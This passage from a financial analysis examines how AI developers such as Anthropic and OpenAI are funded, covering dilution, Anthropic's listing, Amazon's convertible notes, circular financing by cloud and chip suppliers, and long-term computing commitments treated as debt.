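| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Dilution compounds over successive rounds. Someone who owned Anthropic shares before Series G and sold none still had 86% (0.921 × 0.933) of their earlier percentage stake after Series H.

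Earlier shareholders' stakes rose in value even as their percentages fell. Series G valued Anthropic at $350bn before the $30bn investment, so a 1% stake was worth $3.5bn. After the round, the same stake was 0.921% of $380bn, which is also $3.5bn. If new investors pay a fair price, dilution costs the earlier holders nothing, because the company gains cash worth as much as the shares it issues. After Series H the stake was 0.859% of $965bn, or about $8.3bn, so the percentage had fallen by 14% while the value had more than doubled.

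Dilution costs existing holders money when the company sells shares for less than they are worth, or when it spends the cash badly. A developer that has to raise money every year repeatedly risks selling shares for too little, because it can't wait for a better price once its cash is low.

Companies also issue shares to pay staff, which raises no cash. OpenAI's stock pay was about $2.6bn in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's stock pay would equal roughly 0.8% of a $1.25tn valuation. This is only a rough guide to dilution, because companies record stock pay at the shares' value when they were promised. The dilution is much smaller than that from the March round, but it recurs every year and increases if the valuation falls, because the company must issue more shares to provide the same pay.

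Convertible notes can add far more. *Adding it Up*, a financial markets newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. Anthropic owed Amazon convertible notes that it valued at $130.5bn at the end of September, or $70.91 for each share they could convert into. The notes could therefore become about 1.84bn shares, roughly a tenth of the company.

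Those shares dilute a new investor if the valuation did not already include them. Anthropic's valuation seems to have included them. Series H-1 investors paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split, so a valuation of $965bn implies 16.4bn shares. Anthropic sold another 1.4bn in its November listing and a private sale alongside it, bringing the total to 17.8bn. The *Financial Times* put the company's fully diluted value, which counts shares that options and notes could become, at about $1.49tn at the listing price of $83, or 18bn shares. The difference between the two totals is far too small to include another 1.84bn. If a valuation counted only the shares already issued, it would look lower, and the new investors' percentage would shrink when the notes converted.

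### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI has stayed private, and its latest funding round shows how a developer's bargaining position can change within weeks. In September 2026 it was discussing raising $30bn at a $1.4tn valuation. By late October the valuation had fallen to $1.25tn (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*). Investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round, with the American venture firm Coatue taking part. On 6 November investors paid in the first $11bn, and OpenAI could raise up to $9bn more, sources told Bloomberg (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The maximum had therefore dropped from $30bn to $20bn.

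OpenAI's valuation still rose, so this wasn't a down round. If the whole $20bn comes in and the $1.25tn includes it, the company was worth $1.23tn before the new money, 44% more than its post-money valuation in March. Selling $20bn of shares at $1.25tn instead of $1.4tn also adds little dilution, because existing holders give up 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%. Losing $10bn of cash matters more, because that is almost three months of the cash burn OpenAI expects for 2026.

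It is odd that OpenAI needed the round, because if it had received all of the $122bn in March, it would end the year with about $100bn in cash, even at its higher rate of cash burn. Wheatley writes that people assumed in March that the money would last until a stock market listing. OpenAI presented the new round as an "opportunistic" bridge to that listing, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told staff will come in 2027. It may have wanted a larger reserve, but the numbers fit better if investors are paying much of the March money in instalments. In that case, the 14.3% in the table is the stake they will own once they have paid in full.

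### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, it planned to sell 801m new shares at between $70 and $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors ordered almost seven times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic priced them at $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). That was 41% more than Series H-1 investors had paid in the spring, but the valuation of about $1.5tn was below the $2tn that investors had expected over the summer, before AI stocks fell.

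A share sale can include two kinds of seller. When the company issues new shares, it keeps the money and existing holders are diluted. When holders sell their own shares, they keep the money, the number of shares stays the same and the company's runway is no longer than before. At $83 a share, the money divided as follows:

| Shares | Number | Proceeds before fees | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
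| New shares sold to the public | 956.4m | $79.4bn | Anthropic |
| Extra new shares for the banks running the sale | 147.0m | $12.2bn | Anthropic |
| New non-voting shares sold privately to seven technology companies | 313.3m | $26.0bn | Anthropic |
| Existing shares | 23.6m | $2.0bn | Selling holders |

The first and last rows follow the split that Anthropic (2026) published when it set the price. The second row is the over-allotment option, which let the banks buy up to 15% more shares at the listing price. They bought the full amount. Dina, citing Bloomberg, writes that the selling shareholders were Anthropic's seven co-founders. They received about 2% of the $93.5bn that the public paid. They sold 23.6m shares throughout, while Anthropic increased its own part from 801m to 956m and then to 1,103m. Nearly all the money therefore went into the business. In a listing where early investors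 sell most of the shares, a headline total of the same size would be a poor guide to the company's finances.

The new shares came to about 7.9% of the company, similar to the percentage sold in Series G. A holder from before Series G who sold nothing now owns about 79% of their original percentage, but the stake that was worth $3.5bn is worth about $11.8bn at the listing price.

Preferred stock normally loses its special rights when a company lists, because it converts into common stock. The amended prospectus describes only classes of common stock. The seven technology companies bought Class N shares, which have no votes but the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought. After the listing, the Series H investors therefore most likely rank equally with public shareholders and no longer have the right to recover their $65bn before them.

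### How convertible notes turn into shares

A convertible note lets a company raise money before anyone has agreed on the company's value. The note later converts into shares, for example at a funding round or a listing, usually at a price determined by a discount, a cap or both.

The discount lets the holder convert at, say, 20% less than new investors pay. The cap is the highest valuation at which the note can convert. If both apply, the holder gets whichever price is lower. For a $1bn note with a 20% discount and a $50bn cap:

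| Valuation at conversion | Value of shares using the discount | Value of shares using the cap | Holder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | $1.25bn | cap has no effect | $1.25bn |
| $60bn | $1.25bn | $1.2bn | $1.25bn |
| $100bn | $1.25bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| $500bn | $1.25bn | $10bn | $10bn |

In the last row, new investors pay a share price based on a $500bn valuation, while the note holder pays one based on the $50bn cap. The holder's $1bn buys shares worth $10bn, or 2% of the company, ignoring the new money. An investor paying the full price would get 0.2%, and the other shareholders give up the difference. Above a valuation of $62.5bn, the cap gives the holder a lower price than the discount does, and the holder's shares rise in proportion to the company's value, as they would for a shareholder who had invested at $50bn.

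Amazon put $8bn into Anthropic's notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, and has since converted some of them into preferred stock. The conversion terms aren't public, but they can be roughly estimated. If the $6.2bn that Anthropic owed Amazon at the end of June is the face value of the remaining notes, and they convert into 1.84bn shares, then Amazon is paying about $3.40 a share. The listing price was about 25 times that. At the May 2026 share count, $3.40 a share implies a valuation of around $55bn, close to the $61.5bn at which investors valued Anthropic in March 2025.

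Notes can also let an investor that has reached a limit on its shareholding put in more money. Google agreed to buy about $10bn of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the listing price. If the purchase would have pushed its stake above a contractual ownership threshold, it could buy fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

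### The holder's gain as the developer's loss

Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was $80.7bn, of which $72.4bn was a revaluation charge on convertible notes, derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) and SAFEs. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, works much like a convertible note but has no interest and no repayment date. The $80bn figure sometimes given for the charge is the whole net loss.

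The charge arises because a company that carries a note at fair value has to record what the note is worth now, however little it borrowed. For the $1bn note in the example, in billions of dollars:

| Event | Cash | Note recorded as a liability | Result reported | Change in shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company issues the note | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares behind the note come to be worth 10 | 0 | 10 | loss of 9 | −9 |
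| Note converts | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Over the three steps, the company gains 1 in cash and 1 in equity. It never pays out the 9, and the loss disappears from total equity when the note converts, though it stays in accumulated losses. If the investor had instead bought shares at a $50bn valuation, the company's cash, equity and ownership would have ended up the same, and it would never have reported a loss.

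That supports Mowshowitz, who dismisses Anthropic's loss because the notes had in effect already converted. The other shareholders did lose out, because Anthropic could have raised the same money for far fewer shares if it had waited. But they lost out when Anthropic agreed the conversion price, and the charge, recorded years later, only reflects how good a price Amazon got.

Amazon has a large gain on the same deal. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred stock at $238.7bn at the end of September, after investing $18bn. The notes made up $146.2bn of that, $15.7bn more than Anthropic recorded for them on the same date. The two companies estimate the value separately, and a borrower's estimate also reflects its own risk of default. At the listing price, 1.84bn shares are worth about $153bn, more than either company's estimate for the notes.

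When preferred stock that counts as equity rises in value, the issuer doesn't record a charge, so Amazon can book a gain on its Anthropic preferred stock while Anthropic books nothing. Anthropic's $72.4bn charge covered notes, derivatives and SAFEs. Cape Fear Advisors wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that "The investor’s gain is the issuer’s charge." That is right for notes but not for preferred stock, which produced most of the $12.3bn increase at Amazon that the newsletter uses as its example.

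Anthropic's loss on its convertible notes and Amazon's gain on them also fall in different quarters. Anthropic's nine-month charge of $94.3bn implies about $22bn in the third quarter. Yet Amazon's net income for that quarter fell slightly from a year earlier, to $20.69bn, mainly because the earlier figure included a $9.5bn pretax gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Accounting rules let the holder of such notes keep increases in their value out of its profit until it converts or sells them.

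Anthropic may report more of these charges. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, Amazon's preferred stock and notes could together become about 3.5bn shares, almost a fifth of Anthropic, but the prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing. So Amazon probably still holds some notes. As long as it does, Anthropic will report a loss on them whenever its share price rises and a gain whenever it falls. Anthropic could therefore report a net profit in a bad year for shareholders, which makes the operating result the better guide.

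### Money that OpenAI's investors could reclaim

A convertible note counts as debt until it converts, and it matters whether the holder could ask for cash instead. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn while a nonprofit still controlled the company and limited its investors' profits. According to press reports at the time, the investors received notes that would become shares once OpenAI had restructured and removed the limit, and they could ask for their money back if it failed to do so within two years.

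By the usual test, this was closer to a loan than to equity, because the investors could demand repayment from a certain date. Most accounts call it an equity round, since everyone expected the notes to become shares. The sum was large for OpenAI, at three quarters of its 2024 operating loss. OpenAI also didn't fully control the outcome, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring.

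OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, so investors could not reclaim their money. By October 2026, when the two years would have run out, the company was negotiating a price eight times its 2024 valuation. Even if the restructuring had failed, investors would have had little reason to ask for their $6.6bn back, and would more likely have used their right to a refund to bargain for better terms.

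The right would have mattered if OpenAI had failed to restructure and its business had also gone badly. Investors would then have wanted their cash back, and OpenAI would have struggled to raise it, because few new investors buy shares in a company that its most recent investors are leaving. Amazon's remaining notes are a much smaller danger to Anthropic. If their conversion price is about $3.40 a share, the shares would have to fall about 96% from the listing price before repayment was worth more to Amazon than conversion.

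## Investment by cloud and chip suppliers

Amazon holds Anthropic's notes and shares, rents computing power to it, resells its models and trains competing models. This makes Amazon a strategic investor, a company that buys a stake in a developer and also sells to it, buys from it or competes with it. A venture capital firm makes money from a developer only if the shares rise, but a strategic investor can make an overall profit even if the shares do badly, provided that the sales that came with the investment are profitable enough.

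Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as primarily "strategic business partners". *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit.

Vendor financing is money, credit or guarantees that a supplier provides to help a customer buy its products. It need not involve shares. Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, worth up to $42bn, are an example. Rijo found that Anthropic can use them only to cover its chip rent and can't draw cash. Broadcom therefore hands over chips and receives a promise to pay later. Strategic investment becomes vendor financing when the developer spends the money with the investor, whether because a contract requires it or because few others can supply what it needs.

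### The terms on which suppliers invest

In most of these deals, the supplier buys shares or notes and the developer promises to buy computing power. By the time Google had invested $2.55bn in Anthropic, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3bn on Google's cloud. Those figures come from press reports collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission.

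The spending commitments have since grown larger than the investments. Anthropic must now spend at least $121.3bn with Google, $110.0bn with Amazon and $44.9bn with Microsoft, according to the amended figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The $18bn that Amazon has invested and the $15bn it may add would cover only 30% of what Anthropic must pay it by April 2036, and the rest has to come from customers and other investors.

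Amazon made a similar deal with OpenAI. In February 2026 the two companies announced that Amazon would invest $50bn, and that OpenAI would add $100bn to an existing $38bn contract with Amazon's cloud business.

A supplier can also invest by giving the developer cloud credits, which let it use a set amount of computing without paying for it. Semafor reported in November 2023 that much of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI that year took this form, and that Microsoft was providing the investment in stages. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so OpenAI would have spent most of the cash on Microsoft's cloud anyway. But a developer can't use credits to pay its staff or rent computing from a rival supplier, as it could with cash.

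Amazon and Google are investing in Anthropic partly in instalments, on different conditions. Amazon's remaining money comes in steps of $5bn, each tied to an amount of computing capacity under the companies' commercial contracts. Google's depends on conditions in certain computing contracts and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if that revenue falls short. If Anthropic missed its revenue targets but kept taking delivery of capacity, Amazon would probably have to keep paying, while Google could defer. According to Zinner, Anthropic has historically exceeded the revenue targets.

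Amazon has another protection on the $6.2bn of interest-free notes that it still held in June. When the notes fall due, it can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. That could be valuable, because cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, as EconoTimes reported. If Anthropic were short of cash, Amazon could keep some of the money it owed Anthropic, while most other creditors would have to wait for Anthropic to pay them.

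AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia, reversed the usual arrangement by offering its own shares to a customer. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 160m AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips (measured by the electricity they use) and the last once OpenAI has bought six gigawatts. Each batch also requires AMD's share price to reach a target, which rises to $600 for the last one. At that price the 160m shares would be worth $96bn, and OpenAI would pay $1.6m for them.

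AMD's warrant for OpenAI works as a rebate paid in shares, so AMD's shareholders bear the cost through dilution. AMD risks much less than an investor that pays up front, because OpenAI earns no shares until the chips arrive. Only the first gigawatt is a binding purchase. Chips that another company buys for OpenAI's use can also count, so OpenAI could earn the shares without raising the money for the chips itself.

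### What suppliers have paid

The headline sums in these deals usually contain the words "up to".

| Supplier and developer | Announced | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13bn by 2023 | $11.6bn paid by September 2025 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50bn, February 2026 | $15bn at once, $35bn conditional |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | up to $100bn, September 2025 | never a binding contract; Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30bn of shares |
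| Amazon, Anthropic | $8bn in 2023 and 2024, up to $25bn more in April 2026 | $18bn paid by June 2026, $15bn conditional |
| Google, Anthropic | up to $40bn, April 2026 | $10bn at once; about $10bn more at the November listing |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic | up to $5bn and up to $10bn, November 2025 | part paid in February 2026 |

Nvidia's promise to OpenAI shrank the most. The two companies signed a letter of intent for up to $100bn in September 2025, but by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling it "never a commitment" (The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026)). In July the press reported new financing from Nvidia, mostly guarantees for OpenAI's leases. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), a website that maps these deals, puts the reported total at $600bn and the guarantee Nvidia signed in August at $105bn.

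Nolan and Rijo put the conditional part of Google's deal with Anthropic at $30bn, whereas Zinner finds from the S-1 that $20bn is still available. Google may have put $10bn of the conditional money into Series H in May, as Amazon did with $5bn of its own. That would reconcile the figures, but it is a guess. Under the contract, Google's purchase at the listing price comes out of the remaining $20bn, so about $10bn should be left afterwards.

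AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic together with Anthropic's promise to spend $30bn on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said its Series G round, announced in February, included "a portion" of the two companies' investments.

Amazon's conditional $35bn may help explain why OpenAI needed its autumn bridge round. Press reports in February said a stock market listing was among the conditions, and OpenAI has not yet listed. Without that money, OpenAI would end 2026 with about $65bn in cash instead of about $100bn. Even $65bn would cover more than a year of its expected cash burn, so the missing instalment is at best part of the explanation.

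### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff wrote that developers had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud, which they called "circular spending". One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But in internal documents, several of the companies appeared to see the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

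One cloud company also said its risk was small because, if the developer ran out of money, the company could resell the capacity it had built or use it for its own products. This would protect the company well when computing power is scarce but poorly if demand for AI falls everywhere at once.

The FTC staff also described benefits that cloud companies get regardless of the developer's share price. The cloud companies had rights to part of the developers' revenue. Some had access to the developers' technology, and at least one saw confidential figures on its partner's sales and customers. One developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own service, so it couldn't release a new model on its own service first. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights it needed to continue the work alone.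 An ordinary shareholder in a failed developer wouldn't have such rights.

Developers also received non-cash benefits, including engineering help and discounts, some of them much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. In return, they accepted exclusivity clauses and spending commitments, which the staff warned could make switching suppliers harder and more expensive. That would also weaken a developer's position if it later needed to renegotiate its bills. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their evidence ends in September 2024, when the commitments were a small fraction of today's, and the published version omits many of the terms.

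### Following $10bn around the loop

Suppose a chip supplier buys $10bn of a developer's shares. The developer spends all of it on the supplier's chips, which cost $4bn to make. The developer then fails and the shares become worthless. In billions of dollars:

| Event | Supplier's cash | Supplier's reported profit | Developer's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys the shares | −10 | 0 | +10 |
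| Supplier makes the chips and sells them | −4 + 10 | +6 | −10 |
| Shares become worthless | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Before the developer fails, the supplier has recorded $10bn of sales and $6bn of profit, holds $10bn of shares, and has spent a net $4bn in cash. When the developer fails, the supplier writes off the shares, and its loss over the whole deal is the $4bn that the chips cost. The developer loses no cash on the deal, because it spent everything it received on the chips. Its creditors can claim the used chips, and its other shareholders lose what they paid for their stakes.

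If an outside investor had supplied the $10bn, that investor would have lost all of it and the supplier would have kept its $6bn profit, leaving the same combined loss of $4bn. The circular deal leaves the total loss unchanged but moves it from an outside investor to the supplier, which reports the profit first and the loss perhaps years later.

The deal's cost to the supplier depends on whether it could have sold the chips to someone else. If another customer would have paid $10bn in cash, the deal cost the supplier $10bn, made up of the $4bn loss and $6bn in forgone profit. If nobody else wanted the chips, the supplier would not have made them without the deal, and the cost was $4bn. Financing customers is therefore cheapest for a supplier when demand is weak, which is also when the financing makes sales look healthier than they are.

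A cloud company rents its chips to the developer, so it still owns them if the developer fails. Its loss then depends on whether it can rent them to someone else.

### The argument that circular deals are unsound

Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article warning of an AI bust mentions these deals. The argument has three premises: suppliers' sales depend on the money they invest in their customers, demand from end users is too small to replace that money, and one company's failure would therefore spread to the rest. Each premise needs a separate answer, because evidence against one often does not refute the others.

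The claim that suppliers fund their own sales is weak for the big cloud companies if taken literally. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2bn in 2025, more than the $13.75bn that the FTC staff counted as Microsoft's investment since 2019. Most of that payment can't have been Microsoft's own money coming back. But OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07bn, so investors of some kind had to fund part of the payment. In the following funding round, two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, promised $80bn of the $122bn. OpenAI's spending depends more on suppliers as a group than on any one of them.

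Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99bn in July 2026, by Francis's figures, up from about $7bn a year earlier. Some of that increase comes from rising share prices. If the whole increase had been new cash and customers had spent it all on Nvidia's chips, it would have paid for just under a quarter of a year's sales, at that quarter's rate of $96.2bn a quarter. Losing those sales would be a large loss, but the estimate is generous and still excludes most of Nvidia's revenue. Guarantees, which let customers borrow from others to buy chips, could add to the sales at risk.

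The usual reply to this premise is that developers also raise money from outside investors. Four investment firms led Anthropic's Series H round (Anthropic (2026)), and public investors supplied more than three quarters of the money it raised in November. This shows that Anthropic could pay its suppliers without their investment, but it isn't evidence of demand from end users, because outside investors can misjudge that demand too.

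Critics who doubt end demand can cite estimates by Bain, a consulting firm. According to Francis, Bain estimates that sustaining the build-out would take $6tn a year of AI sales by 2031, and that today's uses could reach $1.2tn to $1.8tn. These figures bear on whether data centres not yet built will pay off, but they don't show whether today's sales are real. Anthropic's sales have grown so quickly that its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of its revenue a year later, Zinner calculates from the S-1.

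Some of that revenue may be less independent than it looks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use and products, and young software companies pay for them with venture capital. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's existing business customers spend at least 140% of what they spent a year before, and would lower its rating of the company's revenue if the figure excluding Google and Amazon fell below 120%. Excluding customers that rely on venture capital would be harder, since Anthropic doesn't publish who they are.

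Defenders also argue that developers are really using the chips. There is good evidence of this for Anthropic, which rented costly short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 on top of its long contracts. A company that had bought capacity only to please its investors would have had no reason to rent more. But using the chips doesn't prove there is customer demand, because developers can keep any number of them busy training models that may not sell.

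The premise about contagion holds for some suppliers and fails for others. Cape Fear Advisors divided each supplier's contract with Anthropic by the contract's length and compared the result with the supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
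| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | about 2,300% |

If Anthropic stopped paying, the lost sales would have little effect on Amazon, but Nscale, a company that builds and rents out data centres, would probably not survive. Amazon has more at risk in its investment in Anthropic, which it valued in September at about a third of its 2025 revenue, although most of that value was paper gains.

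According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the Federal Reserve noted in its November 2026 financial stability report that chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies pledge to lenders, and often buy shares in the same companies. It concluded that suppliers could lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports some $3tn of AI commitments that large technology companies don't show as debt. A fall in demand for AI would cut Nvidia's sales, the value of its customers' shares and the price of the chips it has guaranteed at the same time.

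A supplier's investment in a developer can be a bet on a good customer or a way of funding the supplier's own sales. The best single test is how much of its computing bill the developer can pay from customers who have no stake in it. Anthropic probably passes now. OpenAI did not in 2025, since its revenue from all customers was less than its bill from Microsoft alone. A second test would come if suppliers stopped investing. Continued sales would show that the investment had been a bet on a good customer, while falling sales and rental prices would suggest that it had been funding the sales.

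### Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare these deals with the telecommunications boom that ended in 2000 and 2001. The telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent young network companies money to buy equipment from them. According to a 2002 account in Treasury & Risk, Lucent ignored its finance department's warnings about weak customers because the loans kept revenue growing at the rate Wall Street liked. Lucent used up $2.2bn of cash in the last three months of 2000.

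eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* collected the amounts in 2001. Lucent had committed $5.7bn of credit to customers the year before. Nortel's commitments stood at $4.1bn at the end of 2000 and $2.8bn three months later. Customers had often drawn only part of the money. Lucent had offered Leap Wireless $1.35bn, for example, and Leap owed it $111m. As with the AI deals, the headline sums were much larger than the amounts at risk.

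Suppliers often lost the money that customers had drawn. Nortel extended $150m of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4m, about 14 cents per dollar of that credit. Lucent's accounts for the year to September 2001 include roughly $2.2bn of provisions for bad debts and customer financing, nearly two fifths of its commitments from the year before, though part of the provisions covered ordinary unpaid bills.

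The SEC also charged Lucent with a $1.1bn accounting fraud, alleging that staff had won orders in 2000 with undisclosed credits and side agreements. Nobody has shown anything like this at today's suppliers, and a publicly announced circular deal is very different from a hidden one.

The telecom suppliers mainly lent, whereas AI suppliers have mainly bought shares. A network company that couldn't repay Lucent on time went bankrupt, but a developer whose shares fall owes Nvidia and Amazon nothing on them. If the developer failed, however, a shareholder would be unlikely to recover even NETtel's 14 cents. Broadcom's notes for Anthropic are the closest to the telecom suppliers' loans, because they are debt used in place of payment for equipment. At $42bn, the agreement is more than seven times what Lucent committed to all its customers in 2000, not adjusted for inflation, although Anthropic has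 far more revenue and cash than those customers had.

Lucent's worst case was Winstar, a young telephone company that owed it about $700m. Tech Monitor reported that Lucent gave Winstar several payment extensions in April 2001 and then let it fail. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. The court treated Lucent as an insider and ordered it to return about $188m that it had collected in December 2000, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2009. A supplier that finances a customer and controls what it buys can therefore be ordered to return loan repayments. Amazon and Google are further from that position than Lucent was because they hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

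## Long-term computing contracts as a form of debt

Suppliers also have claims on developers that are neither shares nor loans. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750m of lease liabilities, but it had promised to buy about $665bn of goods and services, mostly computing power. The Information, a technology news site, took these figures from OpenAI's financial statements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

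Most of the $665bn is computing commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing power over future years. Accounting rules treat these contracts very differently from loans.

### Why similar contracts look different on paper

A company that borrows money records a debt when it receives the cash. A company that leases equipment records a liability, equal to the present value of the future rent, only when the equipment is ready for use. A company that promises to buy a service records no liability for the promise and only describes it in the notes to its accounts.

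Suppose a developer needs $57bn worth of chips for five years. It can pay for them in three ways, each of which costs it $15bn at the end of every year:

| Arrangement | Liability at signing | Liability once the chips are ready | Liability after two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows $57bn and buys the chips | none until the cash arrives | $57bn | $37bn |
| Leases the chips | none | $57bn | $37bn |
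| Commits to buy the same computing from a cloud company | none | none | none |

With the cloud contract, the developer would disclose $75bn of future payments in the notes to its accounts at the start and $45bn after two years, but would record none of them on its balance sheet.

Whether a contract is a lease or a service depends on who controls the equipment. If a developer has exclusive use of particular racks of chips and decides what they do, it is probably leasing them. If the developer promises to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company, and the cloud company chooses which machines do the work, the developer is buying a service.

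US accounting rules also let companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet. Years in which the landlord and the tenant could each cancel without much penalty don't count towards a lease's length. The lease liability excludes costs that vary with use, such as fuel that a landlord passes on to a tenant.

Accounting rules distinguish these contracts from debt because a borrower already has the lender's money and must return it, whereas a developer that has ordered computing for 2029 has received nothing yet and owes nothing if the supplier fails to deliver. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, calls the distinction real and sees no sign that OpenAI accounted for its contracts improperly. But because the contracts are left out of reported debt, that figure is a poor guide to how much a company has to pay.

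In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4bn of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2bn six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic's recorded liabilities will jump as each lease starts, between 2026 and 2028, although it took on the obligation when it signed.

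### Four tests of whether a commitment behaves like debt

A better guide than the accounting label is what happens if the developer's revenue falls short. Four questions help to settle this.

- **Is the payment fixed?** A contract that charges only for use shrinks with the business. Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer has to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered.
- **Can the developer cancel?** If it can leave on short notice, it owes only the charges up to the exit date, whatever the headline says.
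- **Can someone else use the capacity?** If the supplier can easily resell it, it loses less when the developer stops paying and has more reason to let it go.
- **What can the supplier claim after a breach?** A lender can demand everything it is still owed. A supplier can often claim only what it lost after reselling the capacity. Take-or-pay terms are harsher, because American courts have generally treated the payment as part of the bargain rather than as damages, so the supplier need not resell first. (Bankruptcy changes these claims again.)

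Anthropic's contracts give very different answers:

| Contract | Fixed payment? | Can Anthropic cancel? | Can the supplier resell? | Supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud minimums | yes | only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, or, with Microsoft, for some undelivered capacity | yes, while computing is scarce | the unpaid minimum |
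| Twenty-year power and data centre deals | yes, rising every year, plus fuel costs without a cap | no general right disclosed | poorly, if the plant serves a single site | take-or-pay charges |
| SpaceX | yes, by the month | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | yes, easily by SpaceX's account | charges up to the exit date |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) classes $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218bn as partly cancelable. Anthropic's minimum cloud payments work much like debt, and so do its power deals. Global Data Center Hub points out that the power deals will outlast several generations of chips, because Anthropic leases its Broadcom equipment for only five years. If Anthropic stopped needing the electricity in year eight, it would still have to pay for another twelve years.

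### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

The SpaceX contract is the least like debt because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25bn a month until May 2029, a total of "nearly $45 billion" according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic could have given notice on the first day, it would have owed three months' charges, or $3.75bn.

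SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, added that the right to end its computing contract with Anthropic began only after three months, as *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out. The earliest exit was therefore early November, about six months after the start. Anthropic owed the full fee for four of those months and a reduced fee for two, so it was committed to paying between $5bn and $7.5bn.

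The two companies have since changed the terms. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) put the maximum at $84.5bn in late September, and by late October it was $120.5bn. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1bn a month from December, when all the capacity should be running. On Cape Fear Advisors' reading, neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. On that reading, Anthropic's firm commitment from 1 December is between $12bn and about $19bn, depending on how the monthly charge divides between the agreements. That is 10% to 15% of the $120.5bn maximum and several times $3.75bn. Once both initial periods have passed, the firm commitment becomes a rolling three months of payments, or about $9.3bn.

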